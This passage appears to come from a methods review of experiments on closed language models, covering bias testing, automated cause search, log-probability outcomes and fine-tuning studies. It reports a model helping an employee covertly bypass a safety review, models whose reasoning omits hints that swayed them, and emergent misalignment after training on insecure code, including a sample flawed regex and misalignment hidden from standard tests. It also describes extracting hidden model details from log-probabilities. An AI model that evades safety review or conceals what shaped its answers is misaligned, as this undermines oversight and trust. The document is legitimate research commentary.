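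The five measures overlap heavily, so the 120 tests cover only 24 distinct comparisons, two of which showed an effect. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because it used 100 patients and a strict significance threshold. The method does detect strong effects, since the gender swap changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers to the question "Is this patient male?"

A simpler control, like the test by Rauba and colleagues, checks only whether an edit changes the answers more than resampling the unchanged prompt does. With ten answers per prompt, 14 of the 24 comparisons passed this test, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect when Yang and colleagues compared them with rewording. The two tests use different statistics, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a researcher who controls only for random sampling will probably attribute to gender or tone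 some effects that any rewording would have produced.

The rewording can be too strict a control. If GPT-5.2 accidentally changes the meaning of a medical case, the tested model's answer should sometimes change too, and this raises the baseline that the effect of the gender swap must exceed.

### Size and direction

Flip rates also don't show the direction of an effect. Suppose that changing the name on 1,000 loan files flips 149 decisions, 120 from approval to refusal and 29 from refusal to approval. Rewording the files flips 141 decisions, 71 to refusal and 70 to approval. The two flip rates are almost equal, but changing the name lowers the approval rate by 9.1 percentage points, while rewording lowers it by 0.1. A lender or regulator would care about the 9.1-point drop, so a study of discrimination should compare signed effects.

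Yang and colleagues measured gender bias using Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, and used a regression to estimate how swapping the person's gender shifted the answer. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. For an undecided model, that would lower the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 percent. The models were almost never undecided, so the gender swap changed the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. A researcher who sees only the models' text output would need a very large sample to find this bias, or biographies that leave the models less certain.

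Their result on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of decisions such as whether to grant someone a loan, is harder to interpret. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average over 70 scenarios. None of the 14 demographic contrasts had an effect significantly different from that of rewording the prompt. But these tests compared only the size of the effects, not their direction, so they don't show whether the model systematically favours one group.

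Rewording a prompt can itself push a model's answers in one direction. In a repeat of an older study of pain treatment on GPT-2 Large, rewording significantly shifted the average probability of denying treatment in all 28 comparisons. A language model that rewrites text may have stylistic habits that push another model's answers one way. The safest estimate is therefore the signed effect of the edit minus the signed effect of the placebo.

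### Automated searches for causes

All these experiments begin with a suspected cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead presents CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that first looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, then tests possible explanations by editing the prompt.

CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of them. It then runs about 10 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the same yes-or-no question about every response, so the rates before and after an edit can be compared. Opus then scores how well the experiments support an explanation for the behaviour, and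 the researchers keep only high-scoring explanations.

In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the real range is 2 to 11. CHIVE found that the parameter names caused the error. Renaming them "a" and "b" cut it from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. Further edits showed that the two names work together:

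| Share of responses with the error | Second parameter called "min" | Second parameter renamed |
|---|---|---|
| First parameter called "max" | 87% | 7% |
| First parameter renamed | 17% | 3% |

Naming the second parameter "min" raises the error rate by 80 percentage points if the first is named "max", but by only 14 if it isn't. A researcher who started from neutral names and changed only the first to "max" would have measured an effect of 4 points and might have dismissed it. Other edits ruled out rival explanations. The error still appeared in 93 percent of responses when the function was shown without the surrounding program, and in 73 percent when a comment explained what the parameters actually did.

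For Gemma, CHIVE completed 1,408 investigations from 4,714 prompts and produced 4,433 claims about the effects of particular edits. Each investigation cost one to two dollars for the Claude models that ran it, not counting the cost of running the target models, which were all open-weight. The method needs only text responses, so it would also work on a closed model, but the first step alone would take about 141,000 requests.

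With 30 responses per condition, the standard error of a difference can reach 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. These thresholds suit a search for causes with large effects, but in lending, a 15-point gap between two names would be serious, and CHIVE would record it as no effect.

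The baseline rate may be too high, because it comes from the same 30 responses that led Opus to flag the behaviour. A behaviour with a true rate of 20 percent has about a 13 percent chance of meeting the 30 percent threshold by appearing in at least nine of 30 responses. Its rate would then tend to fall in the next batch even if nobody edited the prompt. The 50-point requirement makes it unlikely that such a fall would be mistaken for an effect of the edit here, but a study of smaller effects should collect a fresh baseline after choosing which behaviours to investigate.

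CHIVE also includes a check on compound treatments. A separate agent received a description of each edit, wrote its own version and reran the experiment. About 90 percent of the claims were replicated, but the researchers had already removed one-third to two-thirds of the claims because their mechanisms were too vague. Some behaviours have no clear cause, such as when the heroine of a story might change from "Sarah" to "Anna" after almost any edit. The 90 percent figure therefore applies to behaviours with fairly concrete causes.

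### System prompts as treatments

Several of the causes CHIVE found were single lines in a system prompt. One model invented a file name for a tool because of a rule in its system prompt to respond with "NO other text". When Karvonen and colleagues removed that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. In another case, a model was willing to help an employee covertly bypass a safety review, and they traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

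System prompts usually contain many instructions, and the parameter names in randomNum show why testing them one at a time can mislead. A factorial design varies several factors at once and covers every combination. To find out whether a fair-lending instruction reduces discrimination, for example, a researcher could cross the instruction with the applicant's name:

| Approval rate | Name A | Name B | Gap |
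|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| Fair-lending instruction | 54% | 52% | 2 points |

The interaction, which is the difference between the two gaps, measures how much the instruction changes the gap. In this invented example, the instruction reduces it by 6 points. The same data also give the average effect of the name (5 points) and of the instruction (a 1-point fall in approvals), without the need for separate experiments.

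Detecting interactions requires large samples. With 1,000 independent requests in each of the four cells, the average effect of the name has a standard error of about 1.6 points and the interaction about 3.2. An estimated interaction of 6 points would just miss the usual significance threshold. The researcher would need about 2,200 requests per cell for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true interaction of that size. The number of cells also doubles with each extra yes-or-no factor, so ten possible instructions make 1,024 system prompts. Researchers can test a balanced subset of them if they assume that complicated interactions are small.

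Each instruction also needs several wordings. A study that uses only one sentence about fair lending can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of its wording. Suppose the approval rate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, for both the fair-lending instruction and the neutral one. With one wording per condition, this variation alone gives the estimated difference between conditions a standard error of 5.7 points, and adding loan files doesn't reduce it. Eight wordings per condition reduce it to 2 points. The researcher should write the wordings before seeing any results, assign them at random and report the effect of each. If one wording accounts for most of the effect, the instruction's general meaning is probably not the cause.

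Random assignment still gives a valid comparison if any hidden text from the provider is the same in both conditions, but the experiment measures the effect of adding an instruction to that text. If the hidden text already tells the model to avoid discrimination, a second instruction to do so may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model ignores such instructions. Hidden text also makes it difficult to compare companies, since one endpoint may respond more strongly to an instruction simply because its provider hasn't already included it. CHIVE's examples show that one line can be enough to make such a difference.

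### Requests that return no usable answer

Some requests end in a refusal, an error or an answer cut off at the length limit. Dropping them from the analysis can create a false effect, whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined to answer.

Suppose an endpoint receives 1,000 loan files, 500 strong and 500 weak. Under both system prompts the model would approve 80 percent of the strong files and 20 percent of the weak ones, so the choice of prompt has no effect on its decisions. The only difference is that the second prompt makes it decline to assess 300 of the weak files:

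| Outcome | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 440 |
| Rejected | 500 | 260 |
| No decision | 0 | 300 |
| Approval rate among decisions | 50% | 63% |

The second prompt raises the measured approval rate by 13 points only by removing weak files from the calculation. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because the files drop out after the researcher has assigned the prompts.

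Researchers can avoid the error by reporting all three outcomes. For applicants, the second prompt did reduce the share of files that led to a loan, from 50 to 44 percent. The data don't show what the model would have decided in the 300 missing cases. These could all have been rejections or all approvals, so if the model had decided every file, the effect would lie between −6 and +24 points.

With an API, the researcher can also send the same file under both prompts, which gives a better comparison. In the example, 700 files receive a decision under both, with 440 approvals under each prompt, which correctly shows no effect on those files. When refusals are partly random, the researcher needs repeated answers to each file and must assume that a given file's chance of refusal doesn't depend on the decision the model would otherwise have reached.

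Missing answers are common enough to matter. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, and his software failed to extract up to 58 answers per model. He left these out when calculating accuracy.

### Hints and stated reasoning

Young mainly studied whether models disclose what influenced them. Prompt experiments suit this question because the researcher knows what changed in the prompt and can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Young traces the method to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that these features changed models' answers but were not mentioned in the reasoning.

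In its current form, the test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. The researcher adds a hint that points to a different option, for example "A Stanford professor who is an expert in [subject] believes the answer is [target]."
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researcher counts the answer as influenced.
4. A classifier reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

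The result is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues found a share of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans reported that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason at length. Young's own figures ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

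Three studies give 39, 59 and 75 percent for models called DeepSeek-R1. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, that his classifier was more lenient, and that the model served through OpenRouter may have changed. Readers can learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they also know which hints and classifier were used.

Even within Young's study, the results depend heavily on the classifier. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 influenced cases. A combination of keyword search and three other models put the share at 82.6 percent. For hints that appeal to an expert's opinion, the figures were 53.9 and 97.3 percent. The ranking of models also changed, and Qwen3.5-27B was seventh of twelve under one method and first under the other. A keyword search counts reasoning that mentions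 the expert and then ignores the advice, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the advice.

The third step of the test also needs a control. Suppose a model changes its answer 15 percent of the time after any harmless edit, and the changes are spread evenly across the three other options. Then 5 percent of its answers will move to the hinted option by chance. If 25 percent move there, one in five of the answers counted as influenced was not caused by the hint's content. A model that always disclosed a real influence might then score only 80 percent. Young used a temperature of 0, which reduces random variation between runs but not sensitivity to extra text. A placebo hint, such as a sentence saying that a professor has read the question, would show how often the answer moves to the same option anyway.

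Comparisons between models are also weaker because the test counts only the questions on which the hint changed the model's answer. One model may follow hints mainly on hard questions and another on easy ones as well, so their percentages describe different sets of questions. Comparing the models only on questions where both switched would remove some of this difference.

On closed models, the main obstacle is that providers often hide the full reasoning. In a rough keyword count of Young's data, about 87.5 percent of influenced cases mentioned the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6 percent did so in the final answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to discuss the hint.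 Either way, someone who sees only final answers would badly underestimate how often the reasoning mentions a hint.

### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can be accurate without mentioning the hint. A written explanation compresses a complicated computation and has to leave things out, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete. To test this, they sampled the reasoning 128 times per question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90 percent for the small open model gemma-3-4b-it, but below 50 percent for two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference.

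The 90 percent figure is consistent with the model rarely mentioning the hint in any one sample. If each sample has a 13 percent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples is 89 percent. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but someone who reads one sample per answer will usually miss it. Only 36 percent of the mentions the automated judge reported were real, and it found just 31 percent of the real ones.

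Their second argument is stronger. They took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and asked whether it still carried the hint's influence. Let x be the original prompt and x_h the prompt with the hint, let c and c_h be the reasoning produced under each, and let p_h be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

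The experiment measures the direct effect by adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. It measures the indirect effect by removing the hint while keeping the reasoning the model wrote with it. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore helped produce the hinted answer even though it never mentioned the professor, perhaps by arguing for the option the professor preferred.

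This answers the claim that the model adds such reasoning only after it has chosen. But a reader still can't tell why the model chose that option, because a plausible argument for option D gives no sign that a professor's opinion prompted it. Zaman and Srivastava themselves describe the hint test as a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence.

Separating the direct and indirect effects requires control over the reasoning text and access to probabilities, so outsiders cannot run this experiment on most current closed models. The same applies to the design in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which inserts a thought into the model's reasoning, such as a reason to avoid naming Einstein. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) criticises hint tests because each one covers only a particular task or shortcut. It proposes general measures instead,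 but some of them use gradients, which require white-box access.

Outsiders can still look for undisclosed influences that nobody planted. In one of CHIVE's investigations, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When Karvonen and colleagues moved the title from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

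## Using log-probabilities as the outcome

A sampled answer to a yes-or-no question carries little information. Log-probabilities carry more and can reveal effects that a count of answers would miss.

### What the endpoint returns

An endpoint that supports log-probabilities returns them for each token in the answer and for a few of the most likely alternatives to that token. The number of values per token depends on the company that runs the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) surveyed models on OpenRouter for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and received 5 values from Fireworks AI and Azure, 8 from xAI and 20 from other providers. They define the values at a temperature of 1, regardless of the temperature used to sample the answer. The exponential of a log-probability is the probability, so −0.051 corresponds to 0.95.

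Studies with fixed answer options usually rescale the probabilities. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) collects ratings from 1 to 5. It reads the probability p_i of each digit and divides by their sum:

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 + p_5)

For models that return no log-probabilities, the study uses ten samples at temperature 1 instead. This is a rough substitute, because a rating with a 5 percent probability is missing from 60 percent of such sets, and the estimate for a rating with a 50 percent probability has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

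A researcher could also prompt the model to write out a probability, but this may be less accurate than using token probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites a study of health questions by Gu and colleagues, in which token probabilities better predicted whether an answer was correct than the percentages the models wrote. The difference was largest for small models.

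### A shift that leaves the answer unchanged

Suppose changing the name on a loan file lowers the probability of approval from 0.95 to 0.85. The most likely answer is still "yes", so a comparison at temperature 0 shows no effect, although the applicant's risk of refusal has tripled.

Sampling can detect the shift, but only with many requests. For an 80 percent chance of finding it at the 5 percent significance level, the number of answers needed under each name is

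n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.10² ≈ 137

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The first bracketed products are the variances of a single answer under the two names, and 0.10 is the difference to be detected. With log-probabilities, one request under each name returns about −0.051 and −0.163. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so it is better to average a few.

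Reading probabilities instead of sampling answers also makes estimates more precise in studies of many files. In the earlier 4,000-request example, sampling one pair of answers on each of 2,000 files gave a standard error of 0.015. Reading the probabilities removes almost all of the within-prompt variance, which reduces the standard error to about 0.0045.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To compare all the answer options at once, researchers need a measure of the distance between two distributions. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

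JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_k P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ_k Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of option k under the two prompts. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. The shift from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of 0.021. A shift from 0.55 to 0.45 gives only 0.007, even though it changes the most likely answer. The JSD is therefore sensitive to changes near certainty, which flip rates often miss.

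*Compared to What?*, the study that used reworded prompts as placebos, tested how much this sensitivity helps. Its simulations started with a model's real probabilities for 100 patient descriptions and added random shifts of known size. For moderate shifts on one question, the JSD detected the effect almost every time, while the flip rate detected it in only about 5 percent of runs, roughly the rate expected by chance. The comparison favours the JSD because the simulation calculated flip rates from one random answer per prompt. Drawing more answers would narrow the gap but would require more requests.

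The study found the same pattern in real data. On a test set of 1,724 biographies, swapping the person's gender had a significant effect on Qwen3-8B when measured by the JSD but not by the flip rate (p = 0.093). On the larger set of 4,472, the effect was significant by both measures. The average JSD was only 0.004 higher for the gender swap than for rewording, so a statistically significant effect can still be very small.

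The JSD doesn't show which option became more likely. For a yes-or-no decision, the researcher should also report the change in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which shows both the direction and the size of the effect. In the loan example, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.73, a change of −1.21.

### When the first token is not the answer

These calculations assume that the first token gives the verdict, but a model may instead start with "Sure", repeat the question or refuse. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this assumption fails in six open models. It compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written answer. A trained classifier identified the written choice with 99 percent accuracy.

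On 414 questions about public issues, the two disagreed in up to 66.2 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, compared with 13.3 percent for the largest. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the disagreement. The team also used MMLU, a four-option knowledge test. *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), added Google's Gemma-7b. The table shows four of the models from the two studies, all instructed to give only a single letter.

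| Model | Disagreement on MMLU | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7b | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama2-70b | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama2-7b | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-7b | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the first-token method makes it look as if Gemma has almost none of the tested knowledge. Gemma usually began its response with "Answer:" and gave the letter later. Reading the third token instead made its results only slightly more stable under changes to the question. The first-token method can also record answers that a model never gave. Llama2-7b refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, but its first-token probabilities still produced a letter for each one.

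An example answer in the prompt can also distort the first token. When the instructions included a sample answer of "C", the first-token method selected C for Llama2-70b about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the instructions asked the model to start with a single letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

All these models are from 2023 and early 2024. Larger models and those better at following instructions showed less disagreement, so disagreement may be much lower in current closed models. A researcher can check this by collecting a few hundred full answers and comparing them with the first-token probabilities.

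Rescaling the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 1 can hide how unlikely the model was to begin with any of them. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.02 and "No" 0.01, the rescaled figures are 67 percent for "Yes" and 33 percent for "No", although the two had a combined probability of only 0.03. Researchers should therefore report the total probability of the answer options before rescaling. They should also add together the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", which are separate tokens.

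Prefilling the opening words of the answer often makes the most likely first token a valid option label. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), it did so in at least 97 percent of cases for two models, but in only 54 to 77 percent for a third. Structured outputs, a setting that forces the answer into a fixed format, could have a similar effect. However, a user reports in the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 return an empty list of log-probabilities when this setting is on.

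### Truncated lists and longer answers

Some endpoints return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which leaves the probability of every other token unknown. Suppose an endpoint returns five tokens, whose log-probabilities convert to probabilities of 0.90 for "Yes", 0.05 for "No", 0.02 for "It", 0.01 for "I" and 0.01 for "Based". "Unfortunately" is missing, so its probability could be anything from zero to 0.01.

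Chauvin and colleagues fill such gaps with the lowest value on the list. This works for their purpose of detecting changes in an endpoint over time, but it can badly understate an effect. If "Unfortunately" has a probability of 0.03 under another prompt and its true probability here is 0.0001, a filled-in value of 0.01 gives a threefold increase when the real one is 300-fold. A researcher can avoid a false figure by reporting the increase as "at least threefold". For a rare harmful answer, even a list of 20 tokens may give only a bound.

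For a longer answer, adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens gives the log-probability of that exact text, not of the decision it expresses. "I would approve this loan" and "The loan should go ahead" express the same decision, and an API offers no way to add up the probabilities of every text that approves the loan. *Compared to What?* itself warns that measures such as the JSD are not meaningful for open-ended answers when they are based on next-token values.

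### Models that reason first

If a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the probability of approval is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

P(yes | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(yes | x, r)

Here x is the prompt and r is one possible reasoning text. The log-probability of the final "yes" gives only the last factor, the probability of "yes" given the prompt and the one reasoning text the model wrote. That text has usually already determined the answer.

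Suppose the reasoning ends in favour of approval in 95 percent of runs under one name and 85 percent under the other, and the model then gives the matching verdict with a probability of 0.999. A single request returns a probability of either 0.999 or 0.001 for "yes" under either name, so the researcher needs many runs to detect the difference between the names, as with ordinary sampling. Averaging the probabilities instead of counting the verdicts would reduce the number of runs needed by only about 1 percent.

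### What output scores reveal about a model

Log-probabilities also expose information that companies keep secret. In the last step of a typical language model, the scores for all tokens come from a much shorter list of numbers:

z = W h

The list h has d entries, where d is the model's width, a basic measure of its size. W is a fixed table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 scores. The scores for every prompt therefore lie in the same space of at most 4,096 dimensions, and the number of dimensions reveals the width.

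In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta used this property to estimate that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096, which the company had not published. They estimated that such an investigation would cost under $1,000. According to Chauvin and colleagues, other researchers have also used log-probabilities to recover hidden prompts, and Carlini and colleagues used them to recover W itself in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

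Companies therefore have commercial reasons to restrict log-probabilities. The restriction also takes away a way for outsiders to check models, since Finlayson and colleagues showed that outsiders can use the same property to identify which model produced an output and to detect some kinds of updates.

Log-probabilities also raise a privacy concern. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained probes to predict attributes of the input that the query had not asked about. With only the top 20 scores, the probes were less accurate than with fuller access, but they still predicted many of these attributes better than chance, sometimes after training on as few as 100 examples.

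### Which endpoints still offer them

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-token request to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23 percent) returned log-probabilities. Many of these served open-weight models, which researchers could also run themselves. The closed models that returned log-probabilities included the GPT-4.1 series and every available model from xAI.

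Access has since narrowed. OpenAI provides log-probabilities only when reasoning is off, and its two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reject requests to turn it off. Google introduced log-probabilities on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but users later reported that they stopped working on the Gemini 3 previews from one day to the next. A study using log-probabilities from those models at the time would have lost its outcome measure partway through.

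| Closed model | Log-probabilities in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Allowed with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Returned in users' tests with reasoning off |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, until OpenAI shuts them down on 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None, according to users |
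| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Conflicting reports from users |
| Claude | None |

The shutdown date comes from OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternative tokens, but asking GPT-5.2 for two or more caused a server error. GPT-5.4 initially failed in the same way, though one user later received a response after asking for 20. For a yes-or-no question, the chosen token's log-probability is useful even without the alternatives, because if "Yes" has a probability of 0.95, "No" can have at most 0.05.

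Turning reasoning off to obtain log-probabilities changes the system under study. An applicant's name might affect GPT-6 Luna's immediate verdict but have no effect after the model has reasoned about the applicant's income, or it might have an effect only after reasoning. A researcher could use Luna's log-probabilities to screen hundreds of loan files for possible effects, then test the promising files on the larger GPT-6.2 Astra with a few hundred sampled answers per file. The screening would miss any effect that appears only in Astra, so the second stage should also include some files chosen at random.

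## Experiments that fine-tune a closed model

Changing a prompt or a setting leaves the model as the provider trained it. Some questions are about training itself, such as whether a habit learned in one task spreads to others. Outsiders can study these questions on a closed model only by fine-tuning a private copy through the provider's service.

### Two datasets that differ in one respect

Comparing the fine-tuned copy with the original model doesn't separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of further training itself. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, for instance, even when the data are harmless. A better design trains two copies of the same snapshot (a dated version that the provider says it will keep fixed) on datasets that differ in one respect. One copy might learn from 2,000 loan decisions by an officer who favours name A, and the other from the same files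 decided without regard to names. If only the first copy then favours name A in rental applications, the biased decisions are the likely cause.

Training is partly random, so two copies can differ even when their data and settings are the same. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained five copies for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's score on a safety benchmark ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A researcher therefore needs several training runs per dataset as well as many answers. The standard error of the difference between two datasets is

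√[2(σ_R² + σ_A²/m) / R]

where R is the number of runs per dataset, m is the number of answers from each copy, σ_R is the standard deviation between runs and σ_A is that of single answers. If runs vary by 5 percentage points, one run per dataset gives a standard error of at least 7.1 points, however many answers the researcher collects. Eight runs per dataset can reduce it to about 2.5.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on its own answers to the training questions, which taught it almost nothing new. Fine-tuning on answers written by people changed the model's benchmark score much more, so most of that change came from the content or style of the data rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

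### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues used paired datasets in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reprints one such item, in which the code checks a web address against the pattern `https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com`. An unescaped dot in such a pattern matches any character, so an attacker who registered evil-mycompany.com would pass the check.

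The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broader and worse behaviour.

About 20 percent of the model's answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team chose those eight questions after seeing results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent, which is the better guide to how widely the behaviour spreads.

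The control datasets test other explanations for the effect:

| Dataset | User's request | Answer | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Flawed code without a warning | None (the treatment) |
| Secure | Ordinary coding task | Secure code | Any fine-tuning on code has this effect |
| Educational-insecure | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code | Flawed code has this effect whatever the user asked for |

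Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention behind the code matters, since someone who writes flawed code for a security class need not be malicious. They also found that their models behaved differently from "jailbroken" models, which had learned to accept harmful requests. This is evidence that the training did more than make the models less likely to refuse.

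The secure control may not closely match the insecure dataset. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the control as secure code written in response to the same requests, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the two datasets share less than 5 percent of their prompts. If so, the tasks differ as well as the code. OpenAI researchers avoided this problem in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by having GPT-4o write both correct and insecure answers to the original requests, and they reproduced the effect.

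The educational control has a more serious weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on its data and, like the original team, found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added wording that resembled the training requests, such as "I'm preparing materials for my class", 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Copies trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wording. On GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3 percent, so the original result for that model largely stands. For GPT-4.1, the legitimate purpose given in the training requests made the misalignment depend on context but did not remove it.

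The 7.1 percent figure leaves out answers that were incoherent or contained code. This again drops responses after the treatment, which could distort the comparison if one training set leads to more code in the answers than another.

Adding harmless data can hide the effect even more. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversations. Under the standard test, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25 percent when a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string. A researcher who compared the mixture with a control using only the standard questions would have wrongly concluded that a small amount of harmless data prevents emergent misalignment.

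### Replications and explanations

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison on GPT-4o with new tests. The copy trained on insecure code showed misaligned behaviour more often than the copy trained on secure code, by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on their own benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences. They then trained 12 open-weight models in the same way, with two random seeds each. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect with both seeds, three other models showed it with one seed, and seven showed it with neither.

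Both consistent models have more than 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were generally more susceptible. Other results fit this pattern. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson in which misalignment rates on open models were well under 1 percent. But size can't be the whole explanation. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was among the models that showed the original effect most strongly, and it has only 32 billion parameters.

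Two seeds are also too few to classify a model. On a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse after insecure-code training with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein call the result inconsistent because only the second difference was statistically significant. But the model scored worse with both seeds, and more runs might well have shown a consistent effect.

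One explanation, as Dubiński and colleagues describe it, is that training on narrow bad behaviour produces a broadly misaligned assistant persona. The OpenAI study supports this explanation by showing that incorrect advice on health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also caused misalignment, and more of it than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

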